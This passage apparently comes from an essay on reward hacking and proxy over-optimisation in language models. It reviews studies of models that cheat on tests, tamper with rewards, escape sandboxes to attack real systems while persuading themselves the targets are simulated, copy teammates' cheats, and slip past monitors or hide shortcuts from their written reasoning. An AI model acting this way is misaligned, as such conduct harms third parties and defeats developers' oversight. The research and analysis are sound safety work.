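These results do not fit the idea of a proxy that dominates everything else. A model that cared only about passing coding tests would have no reason to frame a colleague, because that would not help it pass. A better explanation is the persona selection model, in which training changes the network's estimate of what sort of character the Assistant is.

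An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the network assigns probabilities to three characters: 99% to an honest assistant, 0.9% to a generally dishonest one, and 0.1% to one that cheats on coding tests but is otherwise honest. The third is the least likely because human writing contains few people like it. If the honest assistant never cheats and the other two always do, a single cheat raises the probability of the generally dishonest character to 90%. But if the instructions allow cheating, the honest assistant would cheat too, so cheating is no longer evidence of dishonesty and the honest character stays at 99%. Training does not literally calculate these probabilities, but the example shows how the same actions and rewards can have such different effects under different instructions.

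A language model's broad knowledge is part of the reason that learning to cheat on one kind of task can make it behave badly on all the others. The model has learned a great deal about what people who cheat are like. A chess program has not, so if it found a bug in its scoring, it would exploit the bug but otherwise stay the same.

Jose and Stastny tried to break the link between cheating and bad character before reinforcement learning began by training Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents, some 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model's answers came to reflect this view, and continued to do so in debates and under hostile questioning. But when the model then learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs,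 compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the other models.

The documents were much better at creating a link than at breaking one. After training on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, a model that learned to cheat gave many more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Pretraining had left no strong link between cheating and consequentialism to override. Jose and Stastny tested only one model and one training environment, and a larger or more specific set of documents might have broken the existing link. Even so, the model's stated view of cheating poorly predicted how learning to cheat would change it.

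### When the score itself becomes the goal

A later experiment at Anthropic came much closer to producing a proxy that dominates. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were hackable. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run by a developer who made no serious effort to prevent reward hacking.

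The resulting model, Hacker-Opus, would do severe harm for a high score. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its closed environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' computers to get an answer key. It did this even after describing the targets as real. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. It was willing to tamper with its own reward as well. An earlier version that had not learned to cheat never carried out an unauthorised attack.

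Yet Hacker-Opus appeared to misbehave only when there was a clear grader and misbehaviour would bring a high reward. In most settings it appeared aligned, and Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or gain reward beyond the current task. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model, by contrast, had become generally untrustworthy.

This is strong evidence against the motivation version of the breadth argument. Hacker-Opus had presumably learned as many human values as any other model of its kind, but although these values still influenced its behaviour in ordinary conversation, they did not stop it from taking a long series of harmful actions when a high score required them. However, the failure was limited to single tasks in simulations, and the researchers had deliberately chosen environments that rewarded cheating.

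Evans thinks that most sophisticated behaviour in language models comes from the characters they play, but that reward hacking may reflect a motive that is not fully part of the Assistant. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) helps to distinguish this motive from a habit. A model might learn to skip difficult tests without caring about reward in general, whereas a reward-seeking model changes its behaviour when its beliefs about what the grader rewards change. The researchers gave models contrasting beliefs about their grader, and found that versions of GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 that had learned to cheat on coding tasks were more sensitive to these beliefs than the originals. OpenAI reports that several frontier models also reasoned explicitly about what the grader would reward at intermediate stages of training, without special prompting and outside experiments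 designed to produce such reasoning.

### How the training target shapes the fault

Each kind of training reinforces whatever raises the score, so the faults it produces depend on what the scoring misses. A model trained to predict text can pick up any vice that people write about, including jealousy and spite. Training on human approval tends to produce flattery, as it did in GPT-4o. A program that checks a model's results but does not check how the model obtained them may reward breaking into a computer as much as solving the problem.

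A language model acting as a judge can detect a crude trick and can often infer what the user meant. But it may miss a mistake in difficult work, particularly if the answer sounds confident and omits its weak points. The policy then learns to make its work look better than it is.

Combining scorers removes some of these faults and makes the rest harder to find. A program that has to pass its tests and also satisfy a judge cannot succeed by exiting early. It could still fail on cases outside the tests, despite convincing documentation of why it is correct. A model may also learn to infer from context which kind of scorer it faces and behave differently for each.

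### Good behaviour can spread too

If learning one bad habit can change a model's character, learning a good one might too. OpenAI published a test of this idea in June 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues. The researchers wrote realistic conversations that called for fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about risks. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded responses that showed the traits. They trained a comparison model on the usual data with the same amount of computing power.

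The model trained on the traits did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. It improved significantly on 30 and declined significantly on three, in the statistical sense. In a stricter test, the 5% consisted only of conversations about health. That model still did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On coding problems that nobody can solve honestly, its score for avoiding reward hacking rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

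The rewards mattered more than the subject of the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, the model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations. Part of the gain from the original rewards came with more refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But the model trained with those rewards also did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused.

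This is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen a broad set of values. It does not show whether 5% good training would be enough when the other 95% often rewards cheating, because the researchers did not vary how much cheating the usual data rewarded. A score of 0.40 also still means a lot of reward hacking. Evans expects narrow good behaviour to generalise much as narrow bad behaviour does, but points out that developers need one particular kind of good behaviour with very high reliability, while almost any kind of misalignment is harmful.

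Values can also be strengthened earlier in training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the material about AI. They tested the models on thousands of scenarios, each with an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help an AI gain resources, avoid shutdown or pursue another goal of its own. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training. The researchers wrote synthetic documents for the situations in the first set of questions but not the second.

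| Material about AI in pretraining | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of misaligned AI (about 1%) | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of aligned AI (about 1%) | 9% | 6% |

The differences between the models shrank but did not disappear after identical post-training. When the researchers instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI was also less misaligned than the ordinary one.

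Tice and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results are checked. The stories they added to the training data also did not protect models from becoming broadly misaligned after narrow training on bad behaviour. They tested models by having them choose between two described actions, which is much easier than behaving well over a long task.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* provided part of the missing test. The researchers trained copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' stories, either the aligned or the misaligned ones, and then put the copies through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning. On questions close to the stories, both kinds of story still had effects in the expected directions, though smaller than before the reinforcement learning. On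 more realistic tasks for agents, the average scores of the two copies did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a model trained on neither kind.

The effects of early training may last longer when later examples reinforce them. Anthropic trained models first on documents about the principles they should follow and then on examples of aligned behaviour. These models were less misaligned in agent tasks than models trained only on the examples, both with 1,250 examples and with 80,000.

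### When task training is likely to win

Task training is most likely to override earlier values when it makes up much of a model's training, often rewards hacks, and leads the model to treat those hacks as part of its character. Its share of training is a less reliable guide than it seems, because a few examples directly relevant to a choice can influence that choice more than a large amount of general text.

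Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested whether fine-tuning overrides values learned earlier, using an invented world where a model picks ships for trading voyages. They trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, even when a cheaper ship is available. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, both versions still endorsed the charter at about the same rate.

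The few contrary examples also led the model to trade compliance with the charter against money. Before, it followed the charter at a steady rate, however much more the compliant ship cost. Afterwards, it followed the charter less often as the extra cost rose. Carlsmith considers values that can be traded off in this way less safe than firm rules in a system with ambitious targets.

Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence even without examples that conflicted with it. Baines and colleagues trained another model on cases in which both motives earned the same reward. Earlier reading about the charter raised the model's rate of following the rules by 34 percentage points when it was trained on example answers, but by only 8 points when it was trained by reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Versions that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word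 and then chose the cheapest ship anyway.

How often hacks are rewarded probably matters more than the amount of task training. In OpenAI's experiment with the stories about AI, scores on nearly all the chat evaluations improved during reinforcement learning on tasks, even though the developers did no safety training. Jose and Stastny's models did not become more misaligned when the researchers patched the environment so that none of the tricks worked. Long training on sound tasks therefore need not damage a model's values. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that whether earlier safety training helps or makes things worse depends on the design of the environment.

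The variety of successful hacks may matter too. Once a model has fully learned one trick, it learns nothing more from problems where every attempt uses it, and Jose and Stastny saw misalignment level off at that point. But if each of 80 environments has a different loophole, the model keeps being rewarded for looking for the next one. This could explain why Hacker-Opus learned to pursue scores in general and not just a few tricks, though nobody has tested this directly.

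Developers can influence whether a model links cheating to its character by changing the instructions, but the effect may depend heavily on the wording. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated in nearly every training attempt while the prompt contained a line that hinted at the loophole, and almost stopped cheating when the researchers removed that line. Dubiński and colleagues found that phrases resembling an inoculating instruction could bring misalignment back, even when the phrases meant the opposite. The problem shrank but did not disappear when models learned from their own outputs or from examples with written reasoning, as they usually do in reinforcement learning. Inoculation also leaves the reward for cheating in place, so it offers less protection against a model that has learned to pursue the score itself.

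## When the assigned task overrides other values during a long run

A proxy can also override a model's other values after training, when somebody gives the model a target. For example, the customer-service model with a limit of ten open complaints may pursue that target unsupervised for hours. If the motivation version of the breadth argument is right, the model's other values should limit what it does throughout. The model should also stop once the number of open complaints falls below ten if the no-maximiser version is right.

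### Runaway consumption in simple tasks

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) looked for runaway maximisation in simple tasks in which a model answers with one or two numbers at each of 100 steps. Two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, each did every task ten times. After each step, the model saw the new state and its reward.

The first task resembles eating to keep one's energy steady. A quantity has a target of 100, random changes push it up or down by a few units, and the model decides how much to consume. Reward falls if the quantity strays too far in either direction, and when it is too high the model can only wait. The second task has two such quantities, which are independent of each other. In the third, the model divides up to ten units of harvest per step between two resources, and each additional unit of a resource brings less reward than the one before.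 In the last, the model harvests from a stock of food that regrows more slowly when little is left.

Both models usually kept a single quantity close to its target, which suggests they could follow the rules and wait when waiting was right. When they had to manage two quantities, they often did well at first but then consumed far too much of one. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption of one quantity by 5 units at a time, with a few interruptions, from 15 at step 31 to 325 at step 99. By then that quantity was nearly 11,000 above its target, yet the model was still keeping the other within about six units of its target.

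Claude 3.5 Haiku began one harvesting run with fairly even splits, then shifted towards the first resource one unit at a time. From step 11 it gave that resource all ten units for the rest of the run. Adding a sentence to the prompt that recommended balance helped considerably, but did not prevent every failure. In one run with that sentence, GPT-4o mini began with an even split, but by the sixth step it was giving all ten units to one resource, and it did so until the end. It finished with 1,105 units of that resource and 125 of the other. If rewards had grown with the square root of each total, as in the earlier example with three goods, one more unit of the neglected resource would then have been worth about three times as much as one more of the favoured one.

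Pihlakas and Kuriakose give no overall failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, explain that averages would hide the pattern, because runs go wrong at different steps and on different objectives. Some runs succeeded to the end, but a model that had started to run away usually did not recover. Ten runs would also be too few to give a precise rate. If five failed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

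### Repeating a pattern or pursuing a goal

The models may only have been repeating themselves, even though these failures look like one goal taking over. After 50 steps, a model's input includes 50 of its own answers, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the model may start to follow the pattern in those answers instead of its instructions. Other possible causes they suggest include a habit of maximising that comes from reinforcement learning, and training on rewards that add objectives together without diminishing returns, like the linear proxy that put everything into one of ten goods.

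The numbers fit repetition better than maximisation. The two-quantity task put no limit on consumption, so a model maximising a quantity could have asked for a million units at once. GPT-4o mini added 5 each time, as if continuing a series. In another run, when one quantity was more than 200 units too high, its consumption of that resource went 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3. A model maximising the quantity would not have consumed less each time, and one returning to the target would have stopped consuming. In the food task it repeatedly harvested 2, 3 and 4 units while the stock was at its maximum, so it was taking too little. The models were not maximising reward either, since reward fell as a quantity rose above its target.

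The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* favours repetition, but leaves open why the problem arises only with more than one objective.

Studies of more realistic tasks also point towards repetition. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that "self-conditioning", in which a model's earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely, is a significant cause of failure in simulated household tasks and online shopping, but adds that training on a particular task might change this. In a simulated stock market, *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that pattern-matching played an important part when agents drifted from their assigned goal. They drifted more by failing to sell unsuitable stocks than by making bad trades. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that newer agents kept to a goal of maximising profit even under pressure to abandon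 it, but often drifted when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted.

A model stuck repeating a pattern is less dangerous than one pursuing a goal, in that it does not try to get around limits. It may order far too much stock, but a fixed limit on orders would stop it. It can still do serious harm where nobody has set a limit and each action matters.

### Attacks on real systems during security exercises

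Stronger models look for ways round obstacles. In 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Its tests before release had not predicted these incidents. The models were doing security exercises, where the task is to break into a practice target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The incidents comprised seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

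| Model | What it concluded about the outside systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | They were part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | They were simulated, until it recognised a real company | The model stopped its attack |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | They belonged to a real company that the exercise covered | The company's system stopped responding |
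| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | They were part of the exercise | The model used up its token budget |

Anthropic identifies two faults. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. Both were most serious in Mythos 5, which released harmful software to the public and used the access this gave it to enter a company's database.

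To measure the bias, the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly described the incoming evidence that way at only 1% of its steps. The internal research model deliberated much more carefully but was also biased. It read 31% of the evidence from that period as real, while a separate copy read 66% that way.

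The researchers also used resampling, which means editing what a model has just seen at a chosen point in the record and rerunning it from there. They did this where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its harmful plan. Adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replies acknowledging this possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued to act outside its test environment about 45% of the time with or without this evidence. An explicit statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet made it abandon its original route, but in 22% of these reruns it still searched for a simulated way to carry out the same plan.

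Another test measured how long a reminder stays effective. The researchers reminded Mythos 5 to keep to the systems named in its task. It stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it analysed closely.

As with the drift in the simple tasks, a model's own recent activity outweighed an instruction it would otherwise have followed. But repetition of a surface pattern cannot fully explain this, because when Mythos 5 could not register an account in one way, it tried several others until one worked. Its actions kept changing while the plan stayed the same, which is much closer to pursuing a goal.

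Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. The automated auditor that ran the simulation was trying to provoke misbehaviour, so these rates are more useful for comparing models than for predicting behaviour in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model also regarded the situation as at least partly fake.

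### How the models reasoned around their other values

The models still had their other values. When the researchers interrupted the internal research model and asked whether it would take its next step if it knew for certain that the target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 cases. It then carried on in 210 of those 225, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plan. When Mythos 5 admitted a chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time.

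Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When the researchers asked who had given it permission, the model always admitted that it had none. In reruns, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. The rate fell to 23% when the system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the user's instructions prohibited it.

These values worked when the situation was unambiguous, and they resembled the filters that Carlsmith recommends. Carlsmith worried that a large enough gain would outweigh such a value, but in these incidents the models found an easier way past the filter, by changing their view of the facts. A model that refuses to attack real companies can still attack one if it has decided that the company is simulated.

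This is a serious problem for the breadth argument, because one false belief can disable many values at once. If a model believes that nothing outside the exercise is real, it can care about people's money, property and privacy and still go ahead, because it thinks nobody will lose any of them. Adding more values of the same kind would not help. The model would need a value that applies to its own reasoning, such as a reluctance to accept a convenient conclusion without checking it.

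The models may have been honestly mistaken, because much of their training takes place in simulations and they had some reason to suspect that they were in another one. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and tools for reading its internal activity gave only weak hints of hidden doubt. But Mythos 5 also contradicted itself under questioning, and it admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers described its answer as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. An honest mistake would be less alarming, since clear information can correct it. It would not support the motivation version, which requires a model's values to affect how carefully it checks before it acts.

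Other evidence counts against the idea that the assigned task overrides everything else. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond its assigned task, coordinated with other agents or hid what it had done. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its exercise, but the command did not work. When the researchers told the internal research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone, whereas a system that valued the hidden information above all else would have kept trying for longer.

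The internal research model's decision to stop provides limited reassurance. When the researchers reran it from the moment it recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. In the others, it might have stopped a little later or continued indefinitely.

Training can change how readily a model gives up. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 partly on tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded it on those tasks only for accepting failure. It released a version without this training, mainly because employees found that version much more usable, and now considers the decision a mistake. In a later comparison, a version with a broader set of such training averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, against 4.1 for the released model. Persistence makes an agent useful, so developers will often have to choose between a more usable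 model and one that accepts failure more readily.

The harm in all four incidents was tiny on the scale from baseline to orthogonal value. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, though presumably few of those runs combined an impossible task with an open internet connection. But the incidents show that a model can stay competent for many hours while working against what its developers want, which the policies that over-optimised a reward model could not do.

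### Consistent and scattered errors

If a proxy dominates a model's behaviour, the model should keep failing in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models do this by giving them the same task many times and dividing their errors into bias and variance. Bias is the error in a model's average result, and variance is the scatter around that average. Suppose a shop needs 100 boxes and its purchasing agent orders 150 every time. The average squared error is 2,500, and all of it is bias. If the agent instead orders 50 boxes half the time and 150 the other half, the average squared error is still 2,500, but all of it is variance. The researchers call the share of total error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

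The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. When they split attempts at the same question into shorter and longer halves, the longer attempts also varied more, so the difficulty of the tasks does not fully explain the pattern.

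More capable models were not consistently more coherent. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, they tended to be more scattered, although that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of various sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias (consistent error) fell faster than variance (scattered error). They seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

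Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They note that random errors build up over a long run unless something corrects them. Averaging several answers to a question reduces random error, but an agent usually cannot undo its actions in the world and try again.

This supports the no-maximiser version of the breadth argument, since errors that differ from one attempt to the next are poor evidence of a single goal. But the tasks had well-defined right answers, and the researchers believe that none of the scores was badly misspecified. They worry that where the training objective is wrong, the error it causes would come to dominate as models improve, because greater capability reduces other errors but not that one. Over-optimisation concerns this situation. The coding tasks measured error as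 the share of tests that the model's program failed, so a model that always cheated its way through the tests would have counted as making no errors.

The measure also compares separate runs, and a model can be single-minded in one run even if it is not in the next. Anthropic's replication can be treated as one task, with each run scored 1 if the model did something severely harmful and 0 if it did not, and with 0 as the right result. If a share p of the runs is harmful, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p), so error-incoherence, the variance's share of the error, is 1 − p. It is 18% for Mythos 5 and 67% for Mythos 5.1. A model that carried out a carefully planned attack in one run out of a hundred would have an error-incoherence of 99%, however determined it was during that run.

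For the same reason, Pihlakas and colleagues did not average their results. If one quantity grows out of control in half of the runs and the other does in the rest, the average looks balanced even though every run failed badly. Errors that vary between runs are therefore good evidence that a model has no fixed wrong goal, but weak evidence that no proxy will dominate within a particular run. If the system had enough power, a single such run might cause a catastrophe.

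### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows that agents' failures may not stay independent of one another. If they did, agents that behaved well could often outvote or correct the others. The study includes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. It could submit correct code, report the fault, or break its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

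Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 with a shared record of each member's submitted code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, while the record was empty, 33% cheated. The difference came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given it.

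When the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped but did not stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents still cheated after seeing one in the record, and the cheat they saw was nearly always labelled as rejected.

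Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may indicate that the group permits cheating, and it also shows agents a method that works. The labels changed behaviour even when the code was identical, so permission matters. But many agents copied rejected cheats, so the method probably matters as well. Agents were also less likely to repeat a cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84) than when it presented the same cheat as a teammate's (84 of 84).

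Neither explanation requires a model that cares about passing tests above everything else, because such a model would usually have cheated alone. The agents seem to have revised their view of what was acceptable, much as Opus 4.7 assumed that the exercise included a real company. Human writing is full of people who break a rule because everyone around them does. A model that learns from it may pick up conformity along with respect for rules, so even a broad set of human values can include one that undermines the others.

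The habit carried over to new work within a single conversation. After seeing that a cheat had been accepted on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect disappeared.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no submission carried a label. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the round after the first cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the agents did not become generally dishonest.

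Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results do not show how often cheating would start to spread on its own.

Honest agents could greatly reduce cheating by warning their teammates. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a single cheater, but 12 did when an honest teammate had posted a warning in the team chat, and 2 did after a second warning. In another, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat carried no label, but 82% cheated after the same warning when the record showed that the check had accepted the cheat.

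## Whether developers would notice and correct the problem in time

Over-optimisation has done little lasting harm so far, largely because people notice it and step in. Developers see the proxy score rising while another measure of quality falls, and they stop training, repair the reward or retrain the model. OpenAI's withdrawal of the sycophantic GPT-4o update after three days is a typical case. If developers always corrected the problem quickly enough, even a model whose values did nothing to stop it over-optimising a proxy would do only limited damage.

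### What a correction needs

Noticing and correcting the problem depends on a second measure whose errors differ from the proxy's. Two reward models trained on the same comparisons share many mistakes, so both scores may keep rising while quality falls.

The second measure also has to stay out of training, and developers can spoil it even without rewarding the model for it, by using it to choose between models. Suppose a company trains a hundred versions of a model and releases the one that does best on a safety audit. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models. If the audit's errors vary as much as real safety does, about half of the winner's lead is luck, as in the earlier example of a chatbot's answers. The audit has still helped the company choose a safer model, but its score exaggerates how safe that model is. The company would need another measure, one it had not used to choose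 the model, to find out by how much.

Someone then has to look at the result in time and be willing to act on it, which can mean delaying a product or releasing a less useful one. Anthropic chose the more usable version of Mythos 5 over one trained to accept failure, and later regretted it. The repair also has to remove the fault, not just its visible signs. When Anthropic gave its cheating coding model ordinary safety training, the model behaved well in conversation but not as an agent, so it would have passed a check that used only conversations.

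### Stopping early

The simplest correction is to stop training early. Developers save copies of the model during training, test each copy on a measure that isn't part of the reward, and keep the best one. They don't need to know beforehand when quality will peak, because they can train past the peak and return to an earlier copy.

A developer who overshoots also loses little if quality falls smoothly. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, with α at 1, a developer who thinks β is 0.4 when it is really 0.5 will train to a KL divergence of 20 nats, although the gold score peaks at 7.4. The policy still keeps 82% of the largest possible gain.

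*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers of general-purpose AI cannot rely on such a gentle decline. Training never produces a model that perfectly satisfies its objective, and the objective is itself only a proxy. Developers could measure how common the proxy's extreme errors are only if they could write the true objective as a formula, in which case they would not need a proxy. They therefore cannot locate the breaking point in advance. The paper concludes that developers need a principled way to limit optimisation, either by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent.

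The argument is right that nobody can calculate the breaking point, but its assumption that severe harm is the plausible default is less convincing. The mathematical results behind it cover particular families of probability distributions, and not knowing which family applies is not evidence for the worst one. Imperfect training can also limit harm as well as cause it, because a model that fails to satisfy its objective also fails to maximise the flawed parts of that objective. A safety margin is also hard to choose without some idea of where the danger begins.

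In practice, it matters more whether developers can safely find the breaking point by passing it. They usually can when training against a reward model, because the result is a batch of bad text and they still have an older copy of the model. They have less room for error with an agent pursuing a target in its prompt. The equivalent of early stopping is then a limit on time, spending or the number of actions, and restoring an older copy of the model does not reverse what the agent has already done.

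### The record so far

Developers have often acted fast once they knew about a problem. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes how agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki, mainly to help one another with a web-search task. Their activity fell sharply a day after OpenAI found out, probably because the company intervened.

Other agents can help people notice the problem. Google DeepMind gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on and told them not to cheat. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that one agent found a way to exploit the grader and the exploit spread in 27 minutes. 14% of the agents cheated, but about a quarter reported the cheating.

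Some faults have also become rarer in newer models. Two later models did severe harm much less often than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercise, and Anthropic reports that biased reasoning has generally declined across its released models. The company could not find a single root cause, but thinks additional alignment training may explain part of the improvement. The incidents also happened without the safeguards Anthropic puts around its released models. Anthropic tested those safeguards on the records and found that one product's cyberattack filters would have blocked all three incidents it had studied closely.

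The same incidents show how slow detection and correction can be. One took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, after its first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it. In its first public account, in July, Anthropic described the other three as closer to operational failures, because the models had kept writing that they were in a simulation. It decided that this reasoning was biased only after further experiments. Under the first diagnosis, the remedy was to isolate the test systems better, but under the second, training also needed to change. A delay of months was tolerable because the harm was small and the models were no longer causing it.

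Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a more general reason to expect enough time. They regard advanced AI as transformative, but think slow change in people and organisations will limit the pace of its effects more than the technology's capabilities will. They want a broad set of defences, of which alignment is only one, and they call society's resilience the most neglected. For example, a hospital that can still run its wards when its scheduling agent fails is protected whether the agent over-optimised a target or crashed. They write that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform, so they do not assume that this protection will appear by itself.

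### Faults that nobody thought to test for

Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal how severely misaligned Mythos 5 was. The company had never run a test using a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. It has since added such a test, but expects that other gaps remain.

Gaps like this are hard to close because faults can depend on combinations of circumstances. If testers list 100 features a task might have, they can check each one with 100 tests, but checking every pair takes 4,950 tests and checking every set of three takes 161,700. The testers may also have left the relevant feature off the list. They therefore face the same difficulty as the designers in Marklund and colleagues' argument, who try to patch an objective one failure at a time.

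Sometimes developers lack a whole kind of measurement. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has an unusually strong ability to control what it writes in its reasoning, stronger than any current model's. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the benchmark for that ability did not exist yet. The ability matters because developers read a model's reasoning to find out what it is doing.

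Independent measures may also become less reliable as the work gets harder to judge. Suppose 2% of a model's work has a serious fault, and reviewers catch 90% of these faults. They will find faults in 1.8% of the work. If a later model does work so difficult that reviewers catch only 30% of serious faults, and 6% of it is faulty, they will again find faults in 1.8%, even though the real rate has tripled. A fall in the rate of detected faults is therefore reassuring only if reviewers still catch about the same share of faults.

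Using AI models as reviewers helps only if they do not make the same mistakes as the model under review. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' written reasoning afterwards. It caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed. Anthropic also says that improving monitoring and reducing reward hacking in reinforcement learning both become harder as models advance.

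### How a penalty made shortcuts harder to see

An accident at Google shows how training can damage a measure that developers rely on. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A model can avoid such a penalty equally well by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

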